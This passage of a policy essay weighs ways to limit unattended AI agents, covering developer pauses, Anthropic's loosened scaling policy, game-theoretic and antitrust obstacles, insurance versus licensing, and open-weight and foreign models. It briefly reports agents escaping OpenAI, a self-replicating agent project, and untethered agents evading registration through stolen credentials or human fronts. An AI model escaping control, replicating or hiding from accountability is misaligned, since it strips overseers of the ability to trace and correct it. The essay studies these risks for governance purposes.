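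Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that AI turns out well 90 per cent of the time with a pause and 50 per cent of the time without one. A wave of resignations that raised the chance of a pause to 15 per cent would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome (0.05 × 0.4). The resignations would do more good than harm only if they lowered the chance of a good outcome without a pause by less than about 2.4 points (0.02 ÷ 0.85). If that chance were only 10 per cent to begin with, the limit would be about 4.7 points. Resigning is therefore easier to justify for people who expect a race to end badly.

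Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A will probably fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he suspects that moderate versions of SURA would help even under Plan C, though he is unsure.

Employees who want a tool-only norm could also take the milder step of staying at their company but refusing to work on unattended modes. This would avoid most of Alexander's objection, because the company would keep its safety researchers and its lead, but it would have to find other people to build those modes. Refusing would only work if many employees did it at once.

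### A developer that does not build agents

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop AI without agency. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30m from donors such as the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, Skype's founding engineer.

LawZero designed Scientist AI in response to the way companies train chatbots. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the consequences of its answers, which leads to flattery and to goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI is built around a Predictor that is trained only to model the world accurately, never to act in it.

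LawZero's researchers argue that agency depends partly on affordances, the actions available to a system, and partly on goal-directedness. Adding an approval step to an ordinary model restricts its affordances but leaves any goals it has learned unchanged. The Predictor is meant to have no goals of its own, so it could be a more reliable tool than a chatbot with an approval step. A programmer could still make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer.

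LawZero is an example of abstention, but it had no agent business to give up. Its budget is also tiny by industry standards. Its initial funding was 0.3 per cent of the $10bn in spending that would make a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, though LawZero (2026) has since announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. One of LawZero's stated aims is the oversight of agents. If the Predictor proved good at catching dangerous actions, companies could more safely let their agents run unattended and would probably sell more of them.

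### Promises that companies loosened

Anthropic made a more demanding promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker policy.

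Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- The thresholds were too ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies finish after more powerful models are already available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
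- A company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

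These are serious reasons, especially the problem of measurement. But Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise before it had to stop to keep it, so outsiders never learned whether the company meant it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some no longer give any weight to laboratories' safety commitments.

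The original policy led Anthropic to introduce stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what the company considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, added in April 2025, that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

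None of these promises committed a developer to building only tools. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy, and that they now run code and take multi-step actions without supervision. The policy did not prevent that change. Even if its models become able to replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, rather than have a person approve each step.

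### When would abstention last?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two identical firms can each sell tools or agents. If both sell tools, each earns $6m a year. A firm that sells agents alone earns $10m and leaves its rival with $2m, and if both sell agents, each earns $7m. Each firm that sells agents also costs both of them $2m a year on average, because its accidents frighten customers and lead to lawsuits. After subtracting those losses, the invented payoffs are:

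| | Firm B sells tools | Firm B sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A sells tools** | A: $6m, B: $6m | A: $0, B: $8m |
| **Firm A sells agents** | A: $8m, B: $0 | A: $3m, B: $3m |

A and B each earn more by selling agents, whatever the other does. Both therefore sell agents and earn $3m each, although each would earn $6m if both kept to tools. A promise alone would not change this, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

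#### Pressure from outside

Now suppose that something costs every seller of agents an extra amount f each year. It could be damages, an insurance premium, or customers who take their business elsewhere. The result depends on the size of f:

- Below $2m, both firms still sell agents.
- Between $2m and $3m, each firm prefers tools if its rival sells tools, and agents if its rival sells agents.
- Above $3m, each firm prefers tools whatever its rival does.

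A norm is most useful in the middle range, where a firm will avoid agents if it is confident that its rival will too. Liability and insurance therefore do not have to be strong enough to keep firms away from agents on their own. But these payoffs are based on the assumption that agents make the industry as a whole poorer. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that major developers overestimate the private benefits of racing and underestimate its risks, though investors evidently disagree so far.

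Investors could apply pressure too. Someone who owned equal stakes in both firms would want them to sell tools, because together they would earn $12m instead of $6m. Nvidia and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Nvidia also sells them chips and Microsoft sells agents itself.

#### Conditional pledges and verification

Each firm could instead promise to abstain as long as the other does. Cheating then brings in an extra $2m a year until the rival finds out, and costs $3m a year afterwards. If a firm values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, and cheating takes k years to discover, the pledge holds when

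δ^k ≥ (8 − 6) ÷ (8 − 3) = 0.4

A patient firm, with δ at 0.8, would keep its promise as long as its rival could catch it cheating within about four years. A firm that sees an even chance each year of the race ending might have a δ of 0.5, and would keep its promise only if its rival could catch it within about 16 months. If being the only firm selling agents earned $20m instead of $8m, even the patient firm would cheat unless it expected its rival to notice within about ten months. And if a few months of secret work gave a firm a permanent lead, the prospect of being caught later would not deter it.

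A pledge not to sell unattended agents would be fairly easy to verify, because customers have to know about a product to buy it, but verifying a pledge not to use them in research would require inspectors inside the companies. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reports that Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. He contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

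One company could also stop first and see whether others follow. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends that a company pause on its own terms and resume if nobody follows. In the table, a firm that switched to tools for a one-year trial would lose $3m, then gain $3m a year if its rival followed. At a δ of 0.8, the trial is worthwhile if the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to follow. Irving admits that a rival's response would be ambiguous evidence, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. He would also move staff from frontier research to alignment and products, so a company that followed his advice might end up selling more agents.

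### Is it legal to agree to stop?

American antitrust law makes cooperation harder because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. A promise by several companies not to sell unattended agents could easily look like an agreement to limit output.

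Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would work like this:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models.
4. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

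The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a contract with one another, a court might automatically rule it illegal. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but could still work like a joint agreement. The features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement.

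Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, which the court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A computing society that forbade its members to build agents could face the same objection. The biologists of 1974 didn't have this problem, because they were giving up experiments and had nothing to sell.

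Within a week of the chief executives' statements in September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of all paying customers, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make customers' subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They will have to prove that several public statements amounted to an agreement, and that customers received less because of it. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust suit pays three times the damages.

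The plaintiffs in the suit covered by Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) do not object if a company slows down by itself. OpenAI paused training in July after the Hugging Face break-in. A week after the lawsuit article, Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused a second time, after agents had escaped again. Because OpenAI was acting alone, the pauses carried little antitrust risk but also placed no limit on its rivals.

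Amodei has asked the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories, or at least to enable them. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption, because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use the exemption as cover for ordinary collusion. He would prefer the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

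A technical standard would carry less antitrust risk than a pledge. Under a 2004 law, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards body's work, and a body that has notified the government owes only actual damages if it loses. These protections do not cover the companies that take part. Felstead writes that the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. AI companies could therefore campaign jointly for a ban on unattended agents, but they would risk triple damages if they agreed among themselves to stop selling them.

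## Are these routes licensing in disguise?

Suppose the law requires $100m of liability cover for any agent that runs unattended. A start-up builds one that pays invoices overnight, and every insurer declines to cover it. The start-up cannot lawfully sell the agent, even though no official has refused it a licence.

A sceptic would call this licensing by private companies. If nobody may run an agent without insurance or a certificate, insurers and certifiers decide who may build agents, and the state decides which companies may insure or certify. Weil accepts that, under his insurance proposal, the government would still "license the verifiers". He thinks this would be simple, because officials would not have to judge which models are safe.

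But a government doesn't need any expertise to stop people from using an agent. Suppose it required $21.2bn of insurance cover, the amount at which the hypothetical firm described earlier switches from the agent to the tool. That would in effect ban the agent, because no insurer sells anything close to that much cover.

### A test for licensing

Five questions show how close a rule comes to licensing:

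1. Does a developer need permission before it acts?
2. Can the body that grants permission refuse at its own discretion, or must it approve everyone who meets published conditions?
3. How many independent bodies can grant it?
4. Can the developer appeal against a refusal, or avoid it by posting a bond (money set aside for victims)?
5. What happens to a developer that goes ahead without permission?

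A rule is licensing only if a developer needs permission, and the other answers then determine how much power the gatekeeper has. Until 2022, for example, most American states that required a permit to carry a handgun had to give one to anybody who met fixed conditions, while New York officials could refuse otherwise qualified applicants who showed no special need.

| Route | Permission first? | Refusal at discretion? | Independent bodies | Appeal or bond? | Going ahead without it | Is it licensing? |
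|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | No | – | – | – | The developer pays for harm | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Usually | Several insurers, fewer reinsurers | Only if the law adds one | Illegal | Yes, without a bond or cover of last resort |
| Optional IVO certificate with a liability shield | No | Partly | A few | Another certifier | Ordinary liability | No, but close if liability is strict |
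| Optional IVO certificate without a full shield | No | Partly | A few | Another certifier | A weaker defence in court | No |
| Compulsory IVO audit (FRONTIER Act) | Registration and an auditor | An auditor can decline a client | A few | Courts can review orders to stop | Fines and injunctions | Partly |
| Voluntary standards | No | Varies | Often several | Varies | Lost customers | No, unless someone powerful insists on them |
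| Professional norms | No | – | – | – | Lost reputation | No |
| Government licence | Yes | Depends on the law | Usually one | Usually the courts | Illegal | Yes |

Liability and professional norms are clearly not licensing. A court can bankrupt a developer after an accident, and colleagues can refuse to work for one, but neither decides in advance who may build. Under a government licence, the state clearly does make that decision. The newest proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of 3 December 2026, whose press release is carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The 2023 outline from the Office of Senator Blumenthal lists conditions for a licence but leaves open whether the oversight body must approve everyone who meets them.

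Compulsory insurance is licensing unless the law gives developers another way to operate when insurers refuse them. An insurer can normally turn down a business customer for any commercial reason without explaining its decision. A developer could therefore have fewer rights against an insurer than against a licensing body, whose reasons a court can review. Allowing developers to post a bond instead would help rich ones. For the rest, the law could provide cover of last resort. Trout describes a joint-underwriting company, a shared pool through which the government more or less forces insurers to offer cover that is otherwise unavailable. If the pool had to accept every developer at a price that reflected the developer's risk, compulsory insurance would work more like a tax than a licence.

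An optional certificate leaves developers free to go without, but the more it is worth to them, the less free they are. For a firm that is strictly liable for all harm, a complete shield like the one California's SB 813 offered could make a loss-making agent profitable, so the certifier would decide whether the firm could afford to sell it. The same certificate would be worth much less to a careful firm under a negligence rule. Connecticut's version only helps a company defend itself in court, so it gives certifiers the least power of the three IVO schemes. But the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) set a cap of five certifying organisations, which would exclude a sixth however good it was.

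The FRONTIER Act combines registration with a government power to stop models. Under the July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has filed a statement of who owns and runs it and paid a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill lists no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The largest developers must also hire an IVO, but only the Commerce Secretary can stop a model.

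A developer that no IVO would accept as a client would be breaking the law and could face penalties of up to $1m a day. Over a year, that is about $365m, or 11 per cent of what a developer at the $10bn threshold spends on AI. Some companies might pay the penalties, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to make them comply.

### How a voluntary review became a gate

Voluntary standards become licensing when someone with power over developers insists on them, and in 2026 the federal government came close to this within weeks. In May the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an order that would let developers submit models for government testing before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning, reportedly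 to relay concerns that a voluntary review could become licensing.

Trump issued a version of the order on 2 June, with a clause saying that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release.

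The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls made the review voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, and its claim that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment is an inference, though a reasonable one. A legal analysis on Mondaq also predicts that the review will be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and national-security scrutiny.

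By the five-part test, this review is worse than the licence Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. Developers appear to need approval, a single government grants it, and a classified benchmark determines which models the review covers. There is no clear way to appeal. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not released the framework. The Center points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

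Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the original order, although they conceded that letting officials help select "trusted partners" for early access would let them favor some companies over others. They thought cancelling the order would be worse, because the government would still get access to models, but through informal arrangements whose terms varied from case to case. Opponents of licensing therefore can't assume that blocking a formal rule leaves developers free from government control.

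### Do competing gatekeepers spread power?

Supporters of private gatekeepers reply that there would be several of them. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers, and a developer that one insurer turns down can try another.

Having several gatekeepers protects developers well if the gatekeepers decide independently. If five insurers each had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a safe developer, all five would refuse it only about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But insurers pass much of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurers. If all five relied on one reinsurer that had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the developer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of finding no cover.

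Insurance for large, unusual risks is often concentrated in a few organisations. The 2012 measures against Iranian oil tankers worked partly because about a dozen mutual associations insure roughly 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and buy reinsurance together. For nuclear power, Trout names one joint-underwriting company, American Nuclear Insurers, and one mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

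Competing insurers often use the same policy wording. In 1988 several states accused four large American insurers of getting reinsurers in London to threaten a boycott unless the Insurance Services Office narrowed its standard liability policy. The Supreme Court let part of the case proceed in 1993, and the companies later settled. Federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the rule against boycotts. Trout notes that this rule would also prevent a mutual of AI developers from arbitrarily excluding a company. It would give a developer some protection if insurers conspired to deny it coverage, but none if each insurer independently decided to do so.

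Certifiers tend to be few as well. The American government recognises about ten credit-rating agencies, and three of them issue about 95 per cent of ratings. AI verifiers would have far fewer customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The FRONTIER Act also has provisions for a market with few verifiers. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client, and Congress's audit office would report each year on how many IVOs existed and what kept others from entering the market.

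Private gatekeepers would probably spread power less than their supporters hope, though still more than a single agency would. Concentration also has safety advantages. Trout wants one strong, independent insurer because it would have the money and leverage to make developers act safely, which would also make it hard for developers to get around its refusal to cover them.

### Cloud companies, app stores and banks

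Some companies can already shut a developer out without a licensing law. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about five weeks. In 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had convicted it.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing. If liability for AI agents became strict, they might demand proof of insurance from every customer that ran one, partly to avoid being sued themselves. A developer that was refused service could appeal only to the company that refused it. All three companies also sell agents, so they would have a commercial reason to be tough on rivals. The developer could still buy its own computers, so this is weaker than a legal ban, but few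 start-ups can afford enough of them.

Buterin gives "debanking", the closing of someone's bank accounts, as an example of companies quietly helping governments to restrict people. Insurers are vulnerable to similar pressure. In 2018 New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun-rights groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, had violated the National Rifle Association's free-speech rights. The ruling gives American developers some protection, but only if they find out about the pressure. That would be harder for a start-up, which would see only a letter declining cover, than it was for the association, which had years of public conflict with New York to draw on.

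### Who can afford permission?

Small developers may be kept out of the market for agents even if nobody refuses them permission, because much of the cost does not depend on the size of the business. The invented firm gains $2.1m a year by choosing the agent over the tool when it has to pay for ordinary harm. If the tests, audits and paperwork for an unattended agent cost $3m a year, this firm would choose the tool. A firm with ten times as much business would gain $21m and keep the agent. Only large firms would then sell agents, which is close to the concentration of power that d/acc is meant to prevent.

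Trout warns that a poorly designed insurance mandate could create "a larger moat for well-resourced firms". If insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, he expects the biggest companies to insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks, while smaller competitors go without cover or pay very high premiums. Even the voluntary federal review could favour incumbents, according to Kristian Stout, quoted in International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

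A legislature can avoid much of this by exempting small firms. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer has to register and be audited yearly only if it has more than $50m in revenue and has spent at least $1bn on AI development over three years. The thresholds for hiring an IVO are far higher, and officials could raise any of them. A start-up that builds an agent on a rented model would have none of these duties.

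These exemptions also make it harder to dismiss OpenAI's support for compulsory audits as self-interest. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan in September. Incumbents often welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but this plan would exempt the smallest rivals. Companies just above a threshold are most at risk, because they would face the same duties as far richer competitors.

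The drawback of the exemption is that it would also cover the thousands of small firms that turn models into unattended agents. Compulsory insurance could reach these firms more cheaply if insurers relied on a standard set of tests instead of inspecting each firm.

### Licences and insurance side by side

Weil defends compulsory insurance by pointing out that drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for the harm they risk. But drivers and nuclear operators also need a licence, as do contractors in many states. An examiner checks whether a driver can control a car, while an insurer makes sure that somebody can pay if the driver hits a pedestrian. New Hampshire licenses drivers but doesn't require most of them to buy insurance. The federal nuclear regulator makes insurance a condition of a reactor's licence. These precedents therefore support adding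 insurance to a licence more strongly than they support replacing the licence with insurance.

Workers' compensation is a better precedent for Weil. Nearly every American state makes employers insure their staff against injuries at work, but employers don't need a general licence to hire people. Those that private insurers reject can usually buy cover from a state fund or a shared pool, and many states let large employers insure themselves if they can prove they have the money. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, as insurers' inspectors and engineers worked to make factories safer. Other changes in industry probably contributed.

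Compulsory insurance can therefore work without giving anyone a veto. But workers' compensation was meant to make employment safer without reducing it, whereas a tool-only norm is meant to reduce the number of AI agents.

### What could a d/acc supporter accept?

When Buterin discusses public funding, he asks for "credible neutrality", which roughly means that a system treats everyone by the same rules and outsiders can see that it does. By this test, a d/acc supporter could fairly easily accept liability, professional norms and voluntary standards. Buterin adds that liability shouldn't apply everywhere, because "the little guy" should be able to take part in innovation without fear of lawsuits.

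Compulsory insurance could avoid being licensing in disguise if the law stated the minimum cover openly, applied it equally to everyone who took the same risk, and offered both a bond and an insurer of last resort. A d/acc supporter would also want to stop insurers from monitoring what customers do with their agents. Premiums would then reflect risk less accurately, because insurers learn much of what they know about risk from monitoring.

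The FRONTIER Act is harder for them to accept. An emergency order can single out one developer, or even restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", while Buterin designed his hardware pause so that nobody could stop one machine without stopping them all. The bill limits this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew a final order. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer can then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

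These powers are a step towards central control compared with having no gatekeeper, but they are probably better than a secret review that depends on the goodwill of one administration. A consistent d/acc supporter could prefer them for that reason. An optional certificate with a full liability shield is not licensing, but that supporter may find it less acceptable because it would remove the liability that Buterin wants to rely on.

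### Does restraint need a gatekeeper?

The more a route avoids licensing, the easier it may be for developers to ignore. An article in Just Security says that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That is true of standards and norms, but only partly true of liability, which can bind an unwilling developer that has enough to lose. Only a requirement that applies before the harm occurs can bind a poorer firm, and that requirement will look like a licence.

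A gatekeeper does not guarantee restraint either. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers recently released six models in three months. If each needed a 90-day review, officials would have about six reviews under way at any time, and they doubt that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the staff for that. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects a pre-release testing requirement to be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It thinks liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, is what would attach consequences to a developer's other duties.

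Adding gatekeepers also makes a refusal from any one of them less effective. Suppose each of five certifiers has a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous agent by mistake. If the developer can try all five, and they err independently, the chance that at least one passes the agent is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). Competition among certifiers protects a safe developer from an unfair refusal, but it also helps a reckless one get a dangerous agent approved. The same arithmetic applies to insurers, although they have to pay for their mistakes.

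A legislature that wanted some advance control could require insurance or a certificate only for AI agents that run unattended. Anyone could then build and sell AI tools without permission. A developer that was refused would lose one mode of its product instead of its whole business, so insurers and certifiers would have much less power to decide who may build AI. Somebody would still have to define an unattended agent, and a government that wanted more control could widen the definition.

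## What about open models, foreign developers and militaries?

An American law that required insurance for unattended agents would bind a start-up in Texas but do little to constrain an army, a laboratory in Hangzhou or a programmer who runs a downloaded model at home. Most of them would not sign a voluntary pledge either. How much this matters depends on which harms supporters of the norm want to prevent.

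### How complete must compliance be?

Ordinary accidents fall roughly in proportion to the number of agents running. If every unattended agent has a small chance of wiping somebody's records, and nine-tenths of the agents stop running, about nine-tenths of the accidents stop too. The fall will be smaller if customers switch to developers that ignore the norm. If half of those who lose their agent do so, accidents fall by only 45 per cent. That would still be worth having, just as drink-driving laws are worth having even though some people still drive drunk.

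Partial compliance may do much less to prevent a catastrophe that a single agent could cause than to prevent ordinary accidents. Suppose 100 organisations each run an agent with a 5 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. A catastrophe within the year is almost certain. If 90 of them give up their agents, the yearly chance falls to 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but the chance over five years is still 92 per cent. This level of compliance would prevent 90 per cent of ordinary accidents, but it would delay the catastrophe by about a year and a half on average.

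This result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If each organisation's yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, 90 per cent compliance would cut the total from about 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, which is as good as the result for ordinary accidents. So a norm that some organisations ignore fails to protect against catastrophe only if those organisations are individually dangerous enough. They may well be, since careful developers are the most likely to join.

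### From download to agent

A developer that publishes the weights of a capable chat model has published most of what someone needs to build an agent. Anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. Turning it into an agent takes the same kind of added software as for any other model, often called a harness, which carries out the actions the model proposes and sends back the results. A programmer can make the harness ask for approval before each action, but a less cautious one can delete that step. Brookings describes Claude Code as a harness built on a closed model, and points out that anyone can build one for an open model. Many people don't need to write their own, because OpenClaw, a free agent program, runs on a user's machine with whatever model the user chooses. Pearson reports in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that thousands of people have already released such agents.

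The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, which matter more for unattended work, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months.

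Estimates for hacking are a little longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Even on the longest of these estimates, if every frontier company sold its best model only as a tool, anybody could run an agent of similar ability within a year. The delay might be longer if open developers learn a lot from the leaders' products, because they would have fewer agents to learn from.

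When an agent like this harms someone, the obvious person to sue is the user, if the victim can find them and they have money. The developer of a free harness probably has little money. Amazon could pay almost any damages and can be sued in American courts, but it could argue that somebody else altered the model and removed its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would remove that defense for foreseeable catastrophes by making publishers strictly liable for five years. American companies might then stop publishing weights, leaving only developers abroad to do so.

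In January 2025, Buterin thought this problem was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway. That has been true so far, though open models are only a few months behind. But a tool-only norm also requires restraint from developers whose models are well below the frontier, since a model three months behind the best can work unattended all night.

### Suing a laboratory abroad

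Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council. An American victim who sued one of these laboratories would first have to show that the court had jurisdiction, which usually requires that the company aimed its business at the place where the suit was filed. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey courts had no jurisdiction over a British manufacturer whose machine had cut off four of a worker's fingers there, because the company had not targeted that state. A laboratory that posts free weights for the whole world could make a similar argument.

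A victim who won a lawsuit against a Chinese developer in an American court would still have to collect the money. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, though they have enforced a few since 2017. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an American representative to accept legal papers, which would make it easier to sue them but not to collect.

Access to the American market is better leverage. In the 2000s plasterboard from China gave off gases that corroded the wiring in thousands of American homes, and one manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, ignored a judgment of about $2.6m. In 2014 a federal judge in New Orleans barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Taishan paid the judgment the next year, and in 2019 it agreed to a settlement of $248m. The ban worked because the group had American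 sales to protect. A laboratory that gives its weights away has less to lose, unless it also sells access to its models.

Governments can cut off access more broadly, but this can push users towards the models hardest to control. After the Commerce Department briefly restricted Anthropic's Fable, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", and the defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models, according to Lawfare.

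China's government could do far more than an American court. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI. A week later, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions would make it harder for foreigners to get the best free models, though nothing suggests that Beijing wants to discourage agents.

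### Armies

People can sue the US government only where Congress allows it, and Congress has excluded claims arising from combat, events abroad or policy decisions. Military contractors share some of this protection. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a company is generally not liable for a design if it followed the government's reasonably precise specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about.

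Foreign governments have immunity too. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by an American who said that Ethiopia had infected his home computer in Maryland with spyware. The court held that Ethiopia was immune unless the whole wrong took place in the United States, and part of it had happened abroad. Someone harmed by an AI agent that a foreign army ran from its own territory would probably lose for the same reason. Regulation has similar gaps. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

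Militaries voluntarily accept some limits on autonomy. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although this doesn't mean that a person approves every strike. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a tool-only norm for one decision, and no authority enforces it. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, because neither seemed to want a machine to make that decision. A similar promise about cyberattacks, where minutes can matter, would require both sides to give up much more and would be very hard to verify.

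### Agents that nobody answers for

CryptoRank reports that Sigil Wen, the developer Buterin rebuked in February 2026, had announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Wen put his name to the project, so a victim would know whom to pursue first. That would be harder to work out if the harm came from a copy of such an agent, or from a copy made by another copy.

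Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or organisation. Its creator might have released it on purpose, died, or hidden behind a shell company. The essay discusses several ways to attach such agents to somebody:

- An authority issues each agent a digital certificate, and the agent proves that it holds the matching secret key whenever it acts. In one version, every certificate needs a human owner on record.
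- Cloud companies refuse to run agents without a certificate. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan compares these to stateless ships, which the law of the sea presumes to be unlawful.
- Anyone who does business with an unregistered agent becomes liable for what it does.
- Registered agents post money that a court can seize. But an agent with no human backer would first have to earn that money outside the system.

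Pearson concedes that an agent determined to hide could evade these checks with stolen credentials, private hardware or a paid human front. The checks would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding, but they would still reduce ordinary accidents and make it more expensive to operate outside the system.

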